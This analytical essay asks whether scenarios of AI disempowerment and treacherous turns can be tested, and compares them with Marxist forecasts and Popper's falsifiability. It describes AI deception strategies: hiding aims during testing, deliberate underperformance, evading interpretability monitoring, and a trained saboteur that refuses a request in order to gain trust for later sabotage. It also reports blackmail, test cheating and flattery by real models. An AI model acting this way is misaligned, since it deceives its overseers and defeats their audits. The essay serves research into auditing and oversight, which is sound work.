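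Most of these measures show how much AI is doing, and people who disagree about the danger could expect the same readings. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expects that humans will eventually do almost none of the work or decision-making. He thinks this could be very good if the AI systems are aligned, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. A rise in the share of company decisions made by AI would fit both his view and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out whether the people affected could still reverse those decisions.

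### The share of income that goes to workers

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, mostly as wages, while the rest goes to the owners of capital. "Gradual Disempowerment" reports that it has been stable in the United States at around 60%. The paper predicts that AI will reduce it drastically, but gives no date.

Suppose next year's figure is also about 60%. In an invented example, someone gives a 30% probability to a collapse that begins within the next thirty years, with every year equally likely, and assumes that it would show up at once. If the forecast is true, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the collapse begins next year. A normal reading is therefore 29/30 as probable as it would be if the forecast were false, and belief should fall from 30% to

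0.30 × 29/30 / (0.30 × 29/30 + 0.70) ≈ 29.3%

One normal year would barely change the forecaster's belief, but twenty would lower it to 12.5% if the forecaster kept to the original thirty years. The yearly figure also changes for ordinary reasons, so a small decline would be hard to interpret.

A dated forecast makes the same statistic much more useful. Suppose the forecaster says the share has an 80% chance of being below 50% in 2035 if the argument is right, and a 5% chance if it is wrong. A reading below 50% would then raise belief in the argument from 30% to about 87%, and a higher reading would lower it to about 8%. These numbers are made up, but the argument would need something like them before anyone could learn much from a normal reading.

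The labour share can show whether AI is replacing workers but not who controls the proceeds, so even a collapse in it wouldn't settle the argument with Davidson, who also expects human wages to disappear. If AI systems don't earn wages, he argues, all income becomes capital income and goes to the humans who own the capital. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that are easy to copy could push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. He expects a small group of owners to become extremely powerful, which is different from all humans losing power.

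Kulveit replied that people could own income in name and have little say over it. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its medieval predecessors collected customs for a king who had a lot of say in setting them and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he no longer has that say. Another reader answered that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later British kings gave way after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. If that comparison is right, there should be open conflict along the way, which would be far easier to see than a change in who really controls an account.

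One LessWrong reader thought the economic argument would still hold even if households became richer, as long as the share of spending that reflects human preferences shrank. Rising incomes would then no longer count against the claim, as with Christiano's similar reply to his critics. Researchers would instead have to measure whose preferences the spending reflects, which is much harder than measuring income.

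### Requests for a concrete story

One reader of the authors' summary on LessWrong couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. The reader asked for a simple caricature in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Without one, they felt the argument was missing "an existence proof".

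One author, speaking only for themselves, replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the reader's assumptions failing completely. The author expected the assumption about AI rights to matter most and to start to fail first. Observers can check this because courts and parliaments change legal rights in public. If people lost most of their influence while AI systems still had almost no rights, this author would have been wrong about the order of events.

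Another author offered a short story in which a government starts using an AI system slightly more capable than humans. Some people want the system's constitution to put world peace first and others want it to favour domestic interests, so it ends up a confused mix of both. Factions then compete to edit the constitution until the system mainly serves the growth of some power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. The story is concrete, but people could still run the power structure, so it doesn't quite supply what the first reader wanted. The same author said that the paper mostly describes what would happen in a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, and accepted that a case for much faster change would be a good objection to the scenario.

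A more productive exchange concerned two imaginary groups competing for power. The humans in both tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible, but those in the second add that humans must stay in charge. A defender of the paper predicted that the first group would win and that its humans would no longer be in power. A critic answered that the outcome depends on whether keeping humans in charge reduces a group's power once or every year. A single 10% loss relative to its rival would leave the group with 90% of the rival's power, while a 10% loss every year would leave it with about half a percent after fifty years. Companies could measure this as AI improves by comparing teams that need human approval with teams that don't. A yearly loss that fell towards zero would be evidence against the paper.

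Davidson also complained that the argument wasn't concrete enough. He couldn't see how Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them and only a few other people to coordinate with. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved were about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

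Davidson then tried to write the missing story himself. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned. People get used to the idea that AI may pursue its own preferences, and they choose products that flatter them and play down the risks. Companies gradually stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects and do less research into what people are losing. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends and return the tiny remainder to their owners. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes that large were unlikely.

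His version would leave evidence. In it, rigorous studies show that people's AI systems have worse judgement, and most people ignore the studies. The systems are reliable on subjects where someone can check the answer but too reassuring about future risks. Researchers could look for that pattern in existing systems. The decline in research would make the evidence scarcer, but people could observe that decline too.

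Davidson also thought it made sense to postpone most of the work, since a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. But if the early stage is as pleasant as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people may see little reason to respond until late. Neither side has said how much time people would have after the first clear sign.

In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, co-author David Duvenaud described citizens who live on a basic income from the state and become something like full-time activists, because the only way left to get ahead is to persuade the government to pay their group more. In his scenario, the resources needed to keep a "legacy human" could instead run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, so keeping the human would start to look irresponsible. People could see most of this happening in household incomes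 and in public arguments about who deserves support.

Other defenders were willing to leave the details open. One person in the discussion of Davidson's post reported hearing the argument described as "indefinite pessimism". A defender of the paper thought this was a fair criticism, because it wasn't clear "what could make us happy about the long-term future even in principle". The first person explained that they hadn't meant it as criticism, since a less definite reason for worry can also be more robust. The defender agreed and compared it to chess, where a weak player can know that a master will win without knowing how.

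The comparison is flawed because chess masters have long records of beating weak players, while there is no record of civilisations that stopped needing people. The forecast can be vague about the route and still be right, but then it needs other evidence, such as the evidence on rentier states. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz called gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". That condition is sensible, but it means that a sudden AI catastrophe wouldn't count against the forecast.

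### Explaining why people resist the argument

In "Shell Games and Flinches", a February 2025 post, Kulveit described how people avoided the argument when he discussed it with them. Some played what he called a shell game, moving the problem from one part of society to another. They said that governments would control a misaligned economy, cultural values would guide a misaligned government, and economic incentives would correct a misaligned culture. Others flinched, his term for getting close to the central problem and then turning away. Some assumed that future AI would solve it.

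None of the reasoning about labour, taxes and competition depends on whether people flinch, though the post may sound like Freud's prediction that people would resist his theory. Kulveit could be wrong about his critics' psychology and right about the economy, or the other way round. The post would become an immunizing strategy only if someone used it to answer an objection, for example by dismissing Davidson on the grounds that he had flinched. Resistance is poor evidence for the argument because people also resist bad arguments.

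The shell game is partly a point of logic, which readers can check. Anyone who relies on the state to save the economy, culture to save the state and the economy to save culture has assumed what they needed to show. Davidson avoids this circularity by starting from human ownership of capital and arguing that people who keep their wealth will also keep their influence over culture and the state. One of the paper's authors complained that he treated the economy in isolation, when losses in different areas can reinforce each other. Davidson replied that he didn't see why the three areas, which start out in good shape, wouldn't reinforce each other to stay that way. Kulveit answered Davidson's economic argument directly by pointing out that property rights depend on a state to enforce them.

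### Counting disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later contributed to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a large attempt to measure what the researchers call situational disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values.

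Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Potential reality distortion might be severe if an assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, as might potential action distortion if a user let the assistant make many decisions in different parts of life.

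Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds. It appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, but that would be about 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%.

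The researchers found no signs of actual harm for value judgements, and wrote that this "should not be interpreted as evidence of absence". That is slightly too strong. About 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion showed signs of actual harm. At the same rate, the roughly 7,900 conversations with that level of potential for value distortion would have produced about 160 cases. As the researchers suggest, users may be much less likely to notice or mention a borrowed value judgement, so finding no cases is only weak evidence against harm. It is still some evidence, because finding 160 cases would have counted as evidence of harm.

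In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, but different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the problem.

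Sharma and colleagues connect their work to gradual disempowerment through competition. They argue that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could start to drift away from what people want.

The rates hardly test this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict a low rate at an early stage, but its critics would also expect a low rate if there were no such process. There is no comparison with people who took their problems to friends, horoscopes or self-help books, and nobody said beforehand what rate would count against the argument. The rising trend would be a little more informative if it held up in a fixed group of users, but people could rely on chatbots for personal advice and still control their governments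 and companies.

A better test would compare the teams directly by giving the same value-laden tasks to people working alone and to people working with AI, and later asking both groups whether the results reflected what they cared about. If the argument is right, teams with AI will win more business even where their work reflects people's values less well. If the work that won business was also the work people endorsed on reflection, this route to disempowerment would look much less likely.

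## AI systems that might hide their aims

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require any AI system to hide anything, but an older kind of story about AI does. In that story, an AI system has aims that conflict with people's, and it behaves well until people can no longer stop it because it knows they would if they found out. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are a version of this. The most detailed published arguments that an AI story can't be tested are about this one, but since 2025 researchers have found ways to test part of it.

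### The treacherous turn

Bostrom made the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The legal scholar John Danaher explains in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that Bostrom thought the first superintelligent AI might gain enough of a lead to decide the future of life on Earth. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so the AI's goal might have nothing to do with human welfare. But whatever its goal, it would probably have a use for more resources, including the ones people need to stay alive.

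Bostrom argued that an intelligent enough AI with bad aims would hide them during testing. As a precaution, engineers could keep the AI in a closed simulated environment, usually called a box, and release it only after it had behaved well in many different trials. The AI would understand what the trials were for and behave well in order to get out. It would show its real aims only once it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual", a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

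An AI could also deceive its testers in less obvious ways. It might deliberately fail the harder tests so that nobody worried about its abilities. If programmers monitored its internal workings, it might realise this and adjust its thinking. It might even let them shut it down, expecting them to build a successor with similar goals. Bostrom allowed that people might briefly be able to catch the AI before it saw the need for deception. But he thought it might then quickly hide that it had ever had the idea.

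If Bostrom is right, a good record is almost as likely from an AI with bad aims as from one with good aims, so the record's likelihood ratio is close to 1. More trials may not help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of having bad aims, and that a bad one has a 2% chance of revealing them in each trial, independently of the others. After a hundred clean trials, the probability of bad aims would be about 3%. Suppose instead that nine out of ten bad AIs can recognise any trial and never reveal their aims, while the tenth still has a 2% chance of doing so in each trial. After a hundred clean trials, the probability would still be almost 19%, and another thousand would hardly lower it.

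### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher noticed that philosophers of religion had already debated a move like Bostrom's. One traditional argument against God's existence starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as the philosopher William Rowe's example of a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. The deer's suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering, so such a God probably doesn't exist.

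Sceptical theists deny that if an evil seems pointless, it probably is. One of them, Michael Bergmann, holds that people have no good reason to think that the goods and evils they know about are representative of all that exist. God would know about the rest and might have reasons that no human could grasp.

According to Danaher, people who want to test an AI in a box reason that if it seems benevolent in trial after trial, it probably is. Bostrom blocks this inference by arguing that human minds are limited and can't follow the long-term plans of a superior mind. Sceptical theists give the same reply to an inference from apparent evil, which Danaher thought had the same structure. He also thought it wasn't obvious that any amount of good behaviour would satisfy Bostrom, who used the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and warned readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

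Blocking the inference creates a problem for theists. Suppose a theist finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and about to die. If apparently pointless suffering may serve a greater good that nobody can see, the theist seems to have no idea whether to help. Critics use this case to argue that the reply to Rowe has absurd consequences and that theists should give it up.

Danaher argued that the idea of a treacherous turn could have a similar drawback, although only for beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide how intelligent it is, a dangerous one might already exist. For example, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might have been waiting to act. He saw two possible responses.

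One response is a reductio ad absurdum: the treacherous turn seems to commit people to absurd beliefs, so they ought to abandon or revise the idea. Engineers have always judged machines by testing them, and this has mostly worked. Danaher also compared Bostrom's argument to David Hume's, that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. People can accept Hume's point and still plan for tomorrow. On this view, AI might be dangerous, but careful testing would count for as much as it does with other machines.

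The other response is that Bostrom wasn't worried enough. If people can't tell a safe AI from one that is waiting, they should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive them. Danaher thought this response might be stronger for AI than for God. God is supposed to have created everything, so everything people see is some evidence of his intentions, whereas tests of a confined AI show only a little of what it might do.

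Danaher didn't choose between these responses. He concluded that people arguing about superintelligence needed to settle how likely a scenario has to be before they take it seriously.

Watson could have been hiding its intelligence only in the sense that nobody could strictly rule it out. Its builders had good reasons, based on its design rather than its good behaviour, to think it couldn't plan a deception. The comparison with Hume doesn't work well either, because the sun doesn't rise reliably in order to win people's trust. A dishonest bookkeeper does have that motive to be careful for the first few months, and employers can allow for it by checking the accounts, without deciding that they know nothing about anybody. If clean trials are weak evidence that an AI is safe, they leave people about as worried as before, which may or may not be enough to justify stopping all research.

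### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Danaher said he was sympathetic and didn't want to ridicule anyone's beliefs as religious. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the company Mechanize, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares more harshly in November 2025. They called the pair's method closer to theology than to science because it uses long chains of abstract reasoning and very few observations to support claims about idealised, enormously powerful beings.

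Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the methods companies now use to train AI systems will give them preferences that are hard to predict and very different from what the trainers wanted. Barnett and colleagues agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists, but they expected the theory to predict something about the many systems already trained this way. They thought its most natural prediction was that people would catch some of today's systems plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that the training data never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one doing this.

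Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book that an AI's friendly behavior is weak evidence that its goals are good. Language models learn to imitate people from text on the internet, and companies then train them to be friendly products. If a model insists that it is friendly, "that's just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its trainers kept training it until it said such things. Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely in some situations, and that most of them would turn out badly if the AI pursued them as hard as it could.

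Barnett and colleagues answered this passage with the example of a coworker who brings in cookies, which might be generous or poisoned. They argued that anyone could dismiss any good behaviour in the same way. But the example leaves out training. If a company drilled all its employees until each of them brought in cookies every Friday, the cookies would be very little evidence of who was generous. Trainers reward a friendly manner whatever is going on inside the model, so a model with good aims and a model with bad ones would both learn it. The likelihood ratio of a friendly manner is therefore close to 1, and people who think that AI is safe have as much reason to accept this as people who don't. But Barnett and colleagues are right that friendliness doesn't make bad aims any more likely. The remaining disagreement is about the prior, because people have known many coworkers and very few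 poisoners but have no similar record of machines that could get away with doing harm.

Good behaviour that nobody trained for is better evidence than a friendly manner. A LessWrong user, S.K., responds to this evidence in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, pointing out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing. This is a good answer to the claim that models should already be plotting, but it also postpones the test until models are more powerful, which is what Barnett and colleagues complained about. A believer who relies on it should say what a model must be able to do before takeover attempts become likely.

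Barnett and colleagues also expect such attempts to be visible. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't easily take over the world either. Systems with that much power could resist control in some circumstances but not in others, so people would see problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that what people learn from weaker systems will have to work on the first try with a superintelligent one. Both could be right, since people might see and fix many failures in systems that could not have killed them and still not know whether the fixes would hold for a system that could.

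Yudkowsky and Soares cite some behaviour of existing models as evidence for their view, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT's flattery of its users after an update. They may seem to count bad behaviour as evidence but not good behaviour, which is consistent up to a point, because everyone expects trained models to behave well and so bad behaviour should change beliefs more. But each new model that behaves well should still make Yudkowsky and Soares a little less worried. Barnett and colleagues accuse them of deciding every time that the new evidence was compatible with their theory all along.

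Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They reply that nothing on the list is alien, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. But language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something people have done. S.K. offered GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a counterexample. Some Claude models seem to share it, and nobody has explained it well. Barnett and colleagues also set aside the strange behaviour that models show when users try to trick them, arguing that future systems won't necessarily face such inputs. Neither side had said in advance what would count as an alien motive.

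Even a successful prediction may not count in a forecaster's favour if everyone else would have made it too. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader recalled someone crediting Yudkowsky with foreseeing how language models now misbehave. The reader answered that researchers had known about such failures for years, and cited a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

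Another commenter defended arguments from logic. There may be good reasons to expect a dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and when researchers produce it in a weaker one, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. The commenter thought this criticism missed the purpose of such experiments, which is to show that the behaviour is possible. Researchers have since also used artificial set-ups to measure how good people are at finding a hidden aim.

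### Searching for aims that researchers planted

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and another team tries to find it. These games show how often a search succeeds when a model has a hidden aim. Without that success rate, nobody can say how reassuring an unsuccessful search should be.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. Their model secretly tried to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train models, and had learned not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Human players can't play again once they know the answer, so the company Anthropic built an automated investigator. It solved the same game 13% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). It tended to get stuck on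 its first idea, and pooling the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools gave access to the model's internal workings and its training data. Researchers later made an open copy of the model, and Anthropic reported that simple methods relying only on the copy's answers failed to uncover the objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models by combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. Some of the models flattered everyone. Others slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An automated investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

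The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone. The best tool, which gave the model many fragments of text to continue, raised this to 58%. Success depended heavily on the models' training. It averaged only about 22% across tools for the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from examples and then gone through the stricter training against confession.

Some behaviours that the investigator rarely noticed in conversation were easy to find with another method. One was the model's special treatment of Anthropic staff. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

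These rates determine how far a clean audit should lower suspicion. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit finds 22% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability to about 8%. If it finds 58%, the probability falls to about 4.5%. A single clean audit is therefore evidence against a hidden aim, contrary to the most sceptical reading of Bostrom, but it is far from conclusive.

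However, auditors also accuse innocent models. *AuditBench* can't show how often, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test with an ordinary Llama model that had no planted goal. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, an automated auditor correctly found no hidden goal only 8% of the time. It usually reported a goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor cleared the model about half the time. If an auditor accuses 92% of innocent models, its accusations have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09 even if it accuses every guilty model.

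Investigators also made false accusations in a game that tested Bostrom's idea that an AI might fail hard tests on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had trained to perform below their ability. The other three were not hiding any ability but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, that were meant to mislead the investigators. After 160 hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They missed one that was hiding its ability and wrongly accused all three that were not. In a second round, they could train the models further and classified two of the five correctly. Showing a model a single correct answer brought out its full ability, but this sometimes also improved models that had not been hiding any. Developers may therefore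 be able to undo this kind of concealment more reliably than they can detect it.

Investigators did much better when the models weren't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade an audit, and added two harmless versions. One researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost those findings when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so their averages looked similar to the saboteurs'.

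One of those saboteurs wrote out its reasoning for a small treacherous turn. In a simulated task, an employee pressed it to release another model without permission. The saboteur considered whether the request was a test, reasoned that refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom for sabotage later, and refused. The refusal alone would have counted in its favour, but its written reasoning revealed the motive. The episode shows that a bad aim can produce good behaviour in a test, and that investigators can sometimes detect this. It doesn't show that ordinary models think this way, because the researchers had trained the saboteur partly on documents about an AI that decides to sabotage Anthropic.

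These checks depend on the model writing down what it is doing, though. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit of clinical models with planted biases. An investigator that could only ask questions did much better with models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning. How often a model mentioned it and how often the investigator succeeded had a correlation of 0.79. A model that wanted to hide an aim would have good reason to leave it out of its reasoning. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes their good behaviour in tests even weaker evidence.

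Researchers planted all of these aims, and nobody knows how well they represent aims a model might develop by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted aims may be easier to find, because the training that plants them changes a small and recognisable part of the model. But Taylor and colleagues point out that theirs may be harder to find than a habit that arises by accident, because a team designed them to deceive.

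Both sides can still explain away the results of these audits. A believer in the treacherous turn can say after a successful audit that a more intelligent model would have hidden its aim better, and a critic can dismiss a failed audit by saying that no real model would be so devious. Either answer might be true, and both sides could make their answers testable by predicting how detection rates will change as models improve. If auditors keep finding planted aims at the same rate in much more capable models that try harder to hide them, the believer's answer will look weaker. If the rate falls steadily, the critic will have less reason to be reassured by clean audits of real models.

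### When nobody is hiding anything

Better audits would do little to test a slow AI failure story. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence even if every system passed every audit honestly. The early years would look ordinary without any concealment, so investigators would have nothing hidden to find.

Slow failure scenarios are in one way easier to test than scenarios in which an AI hides its aims. A deceptive AI might learn about a new test and prepare for it, but the labour share doesn't change just because an economist finds a better way to measure it, so a good measure can stay useful for decades.

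In the auditing game, researchers can plant a hidden aim in 56 models and count how often an investigator finds it, but they can't start a slow loss of human control in dozens of countries to see how many economists notice. Nobody therefore knows how often the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would miss such a loss. The nearest substitute is to look at other predictions of slow or hidden processes, including some whose outcomes are now known, and ask what observers could have told at the time.

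## Marxist predictions of capitalist crisis

Karl Marx's forecast that capitalism would end is probably the best-known social prediction whose defenders have been accused of treating ordinary problems as symptoms of a slow, hidden process. Industrial countries had strikes, bankruptcies and slumps before Marx wrote about them, and his followers took each new one as a sign that capitalism was breaking down. But Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels also made predictions that could be proved wrong.

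### What Marx and Engels predicted

In 1848, Marx and Engels's *Manifesto of the Communist Party* predicted that shopkeepers, craftsmen and peasants would sink into the proletariat, the class that lives by selling its labour. Workers would get poorer as industry advanced, and pauperism would grow faster than population and wealth. Commercial crises would return "each time more threateningly". In 1867, Marx's *Capital Volume One* predicted that fewer and fewer magnates would own the capital while misery grew, until the workers took it from them. Marx expected this to happen "with the inexorability of a law of Nature".

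Engels predicted in *The Principles of Communism*, an 1847 draft, that the revolution would break out at the same time in at least England, America, France and Germany. He expected it to go fastest in England and slowest in Germany.

Some of these predictions were riskier than others. Engels had noticed a crisis nearly every five to seven years since the start of the nineteenth century, so another slump was hardly evidence for anything, since people who thought capitalism would last forever expected one too. The claim that slumps would get worse was a better test. It held up fairly well for a while, because the depression that began in 1929 was far worse than any slump in Marx's lifetime, but no slump in the rich countries since then has been as deep and as long. The claim about pauperism was easy to check because English officials counted the people on poor relief. The share of the population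 on relief fell in the second half of the nineteenth century, partly because the authorities became stricter about whom they helped.

### Bernstein's figures

Eduard Bernstein was a German socialist and a friend of Engels. He and Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the time, had drafted the 1891 programme of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD). By 1899 Bernstein had decided that several of Marx's predictions were wrong, and he used income statistics to argue it. Between 1851 and 1881, the number of English families with incomes from £150 to £1,000 rose from 300,000 to 990,000, while the population grew by about 30%. He had similar figures for Saxony, the most industrial German state:

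| Yearly income | People in 1879 | People in 1894 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to £40 | 828,686 | 972,257 | 17% |
| £40 to £80 | 165,362 | 357,974 | 116% |
| £80 to £165 | 61,810 | 106,136 | 72% |
| £165 to £480 | 24,072 | 41,890 | 74% |
| £480 to £2,700 | 4,683 | 10,518 | 125% |
| over £2,700 | 238 | 886 | 272% |

Marx had written that the number of magnates would constantly shrink, but in Saxony it nearly quadrupled. Workers seem to have been moving from the lowest income group into the next one, which doesn't look like growing misery. But the table is weak evidence about inequality, because when everyone's income rises, more people cross any fixed income threshold, and the proportional increase is often largest at the highest thresholds.

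Bernstein also argued that businesses could merge without reducing the number of owners. The English Sewing Thread Trust, formed about a year before he wrote, had 12,300 shareholders. But 6,000 of them held an average of £60 each, too little to give them much say in running the trust, so the example supports his argument less than it seems to.

In 1898 Kautsky replied to a letter from Bernstein that if the number of capitalists was growing and the number of people without property was not, the theory would be defeated and socialists would never reach their goal. *Testing Marx* (Bartels, Kersting and Wolf, 2023) describes his longer reply of 1899, part of which was ordinary argument about evidence. Kautsky showed that Bernstein had chosen his data selectively, that inequality had risen between 1876 and 1890, and that small firms employed a shrinking share of workers.

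Kautsky also changed the prediction about misery, now holding that it was social rather than physical, a gap between workers' cultural needs and what their wages could buy. Wages can rise for a century without closing such a gap, because needs rise too. Kautsky had some support in *Capital*, where Marx wrote that the worker's lot must grow worse whether his pay was high or low. If Kautsky's reading is right, Marx himself had started to loosen the prediction he made in 1848.

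Others doubted the statistics. Boudin (1907), in *The Theoretical System of Karl Marx*, became suspicious of Bernstein's data because he thought it very unlikely that the middle class could grow while capital was concentrating. Official figures can be wrong, but Boudin's suspicion came from the theory that the figures were supposed to test, so it needed independent support.

Bartels and colleagues returned to the dispute with better data, covering 544 Prussian counties from 1874 to 1913. They used each county's distance from coal-bearing rock to separate the effects of industrial capital accumulation from those of other local conditions. Accumulation increased inequality and the share of income going to capital, as Kautsky had said, but it didn't increase the concentration of capital or the socialist vote. Concentration and the socialist vote both rose sharply in Prussia over the period for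 other reasons, so a Marxist who watched only the national trends would have felt vindicated. Successful strikes were associated with lower inequality, and trade union activity was associated with more votes for the SPD, as Bernstein expected.

### Lenin's explanation

In August 1914 Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) voted to fund the country's part in the First World War, and most socialist parties in the other warring countries also supported their governments. No revolution had occurred in England or anywhere else in the industrial West. Lenin (1916), in *Imperialism and the Split in Socialism*, argued that imperial profits had bought off part of the working class. In his account, a few rich countries earned superprofits, meaning profits above the normal rate, from their colonies and monopolies. Their capitalists spent some of this money on an upper layer of workers and labour leaders,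 who gave up on revolution after receiving comfortable jobs, committee seats and social reforms.

Lenin explained 1914 with an older idea. He quoted an 1858 letter in which Engels told Marx that English workers were becoming more and more bourgeois, and connected this with England's exploitation of the whole world. Yet only eleven years earlier, Engels had expected revolution to meet the fewest difficulties in England.

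In 1892 Engels used the idea to predict that English workers would lose their privileged position when England's industrial monopoly broke down. Lenin accepted that the monopoly had gone by the end of the century. When Kautsky pointed this out too, Lenin replied that England still had its colonial monopoly and that the big banks and cartels were monopolies too. He may have been right about that, but he had replaced the cause Engels named with others whose end would be much harder to observe.

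Lenin put the cost of the bribe at about 100 million francs a year for each great power. Shared among ten million workers, that would have been ten francs each, or a few days' pay. The money could have bribed many union officials, but it was too little to explain a general rise in living standards. Lenin thought high prices and monopolies were still ruining most workers, so here he was repeating Marx's prediction, not excusing its failure.

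He was less exact about timing. He wrote that, on a world scale, it was a minor point whether the workers won "fifty years sooner or fifty years later". That leaves a window of a century, and no one who read him in 1916 could expect to live to the end of it.

### Popper's verdict

Popper came to the question as a student in Vienna in 1919, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was briefly a Marxist. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled that a Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, in the news, in the class bias of its presentation, and above all in what the paper left out. By contrast, Einstein's theory had just passed a test it might have failed. Astronomers had observed an eclipse to check his prediction that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, which nobody before him would have expected.

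Popper thought that some of Marxism's early predictions, such as those about the character of the coming revolution, could be tested and turned out to be false, although people often remember him as saying that Marxism was unfalsifiable. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which Popper called a conventionalist twist. He wrote that people can always save a theory in this way, but only by destroying or at least lowering its scientific status.

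Popper had a different complaint about psychoanalysis, which he thought nobody had ever been able to test. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. The psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, could say that one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would count against either theory. He once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand such cases, and Popper replied that Adler would presumably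 now add this one to the count.

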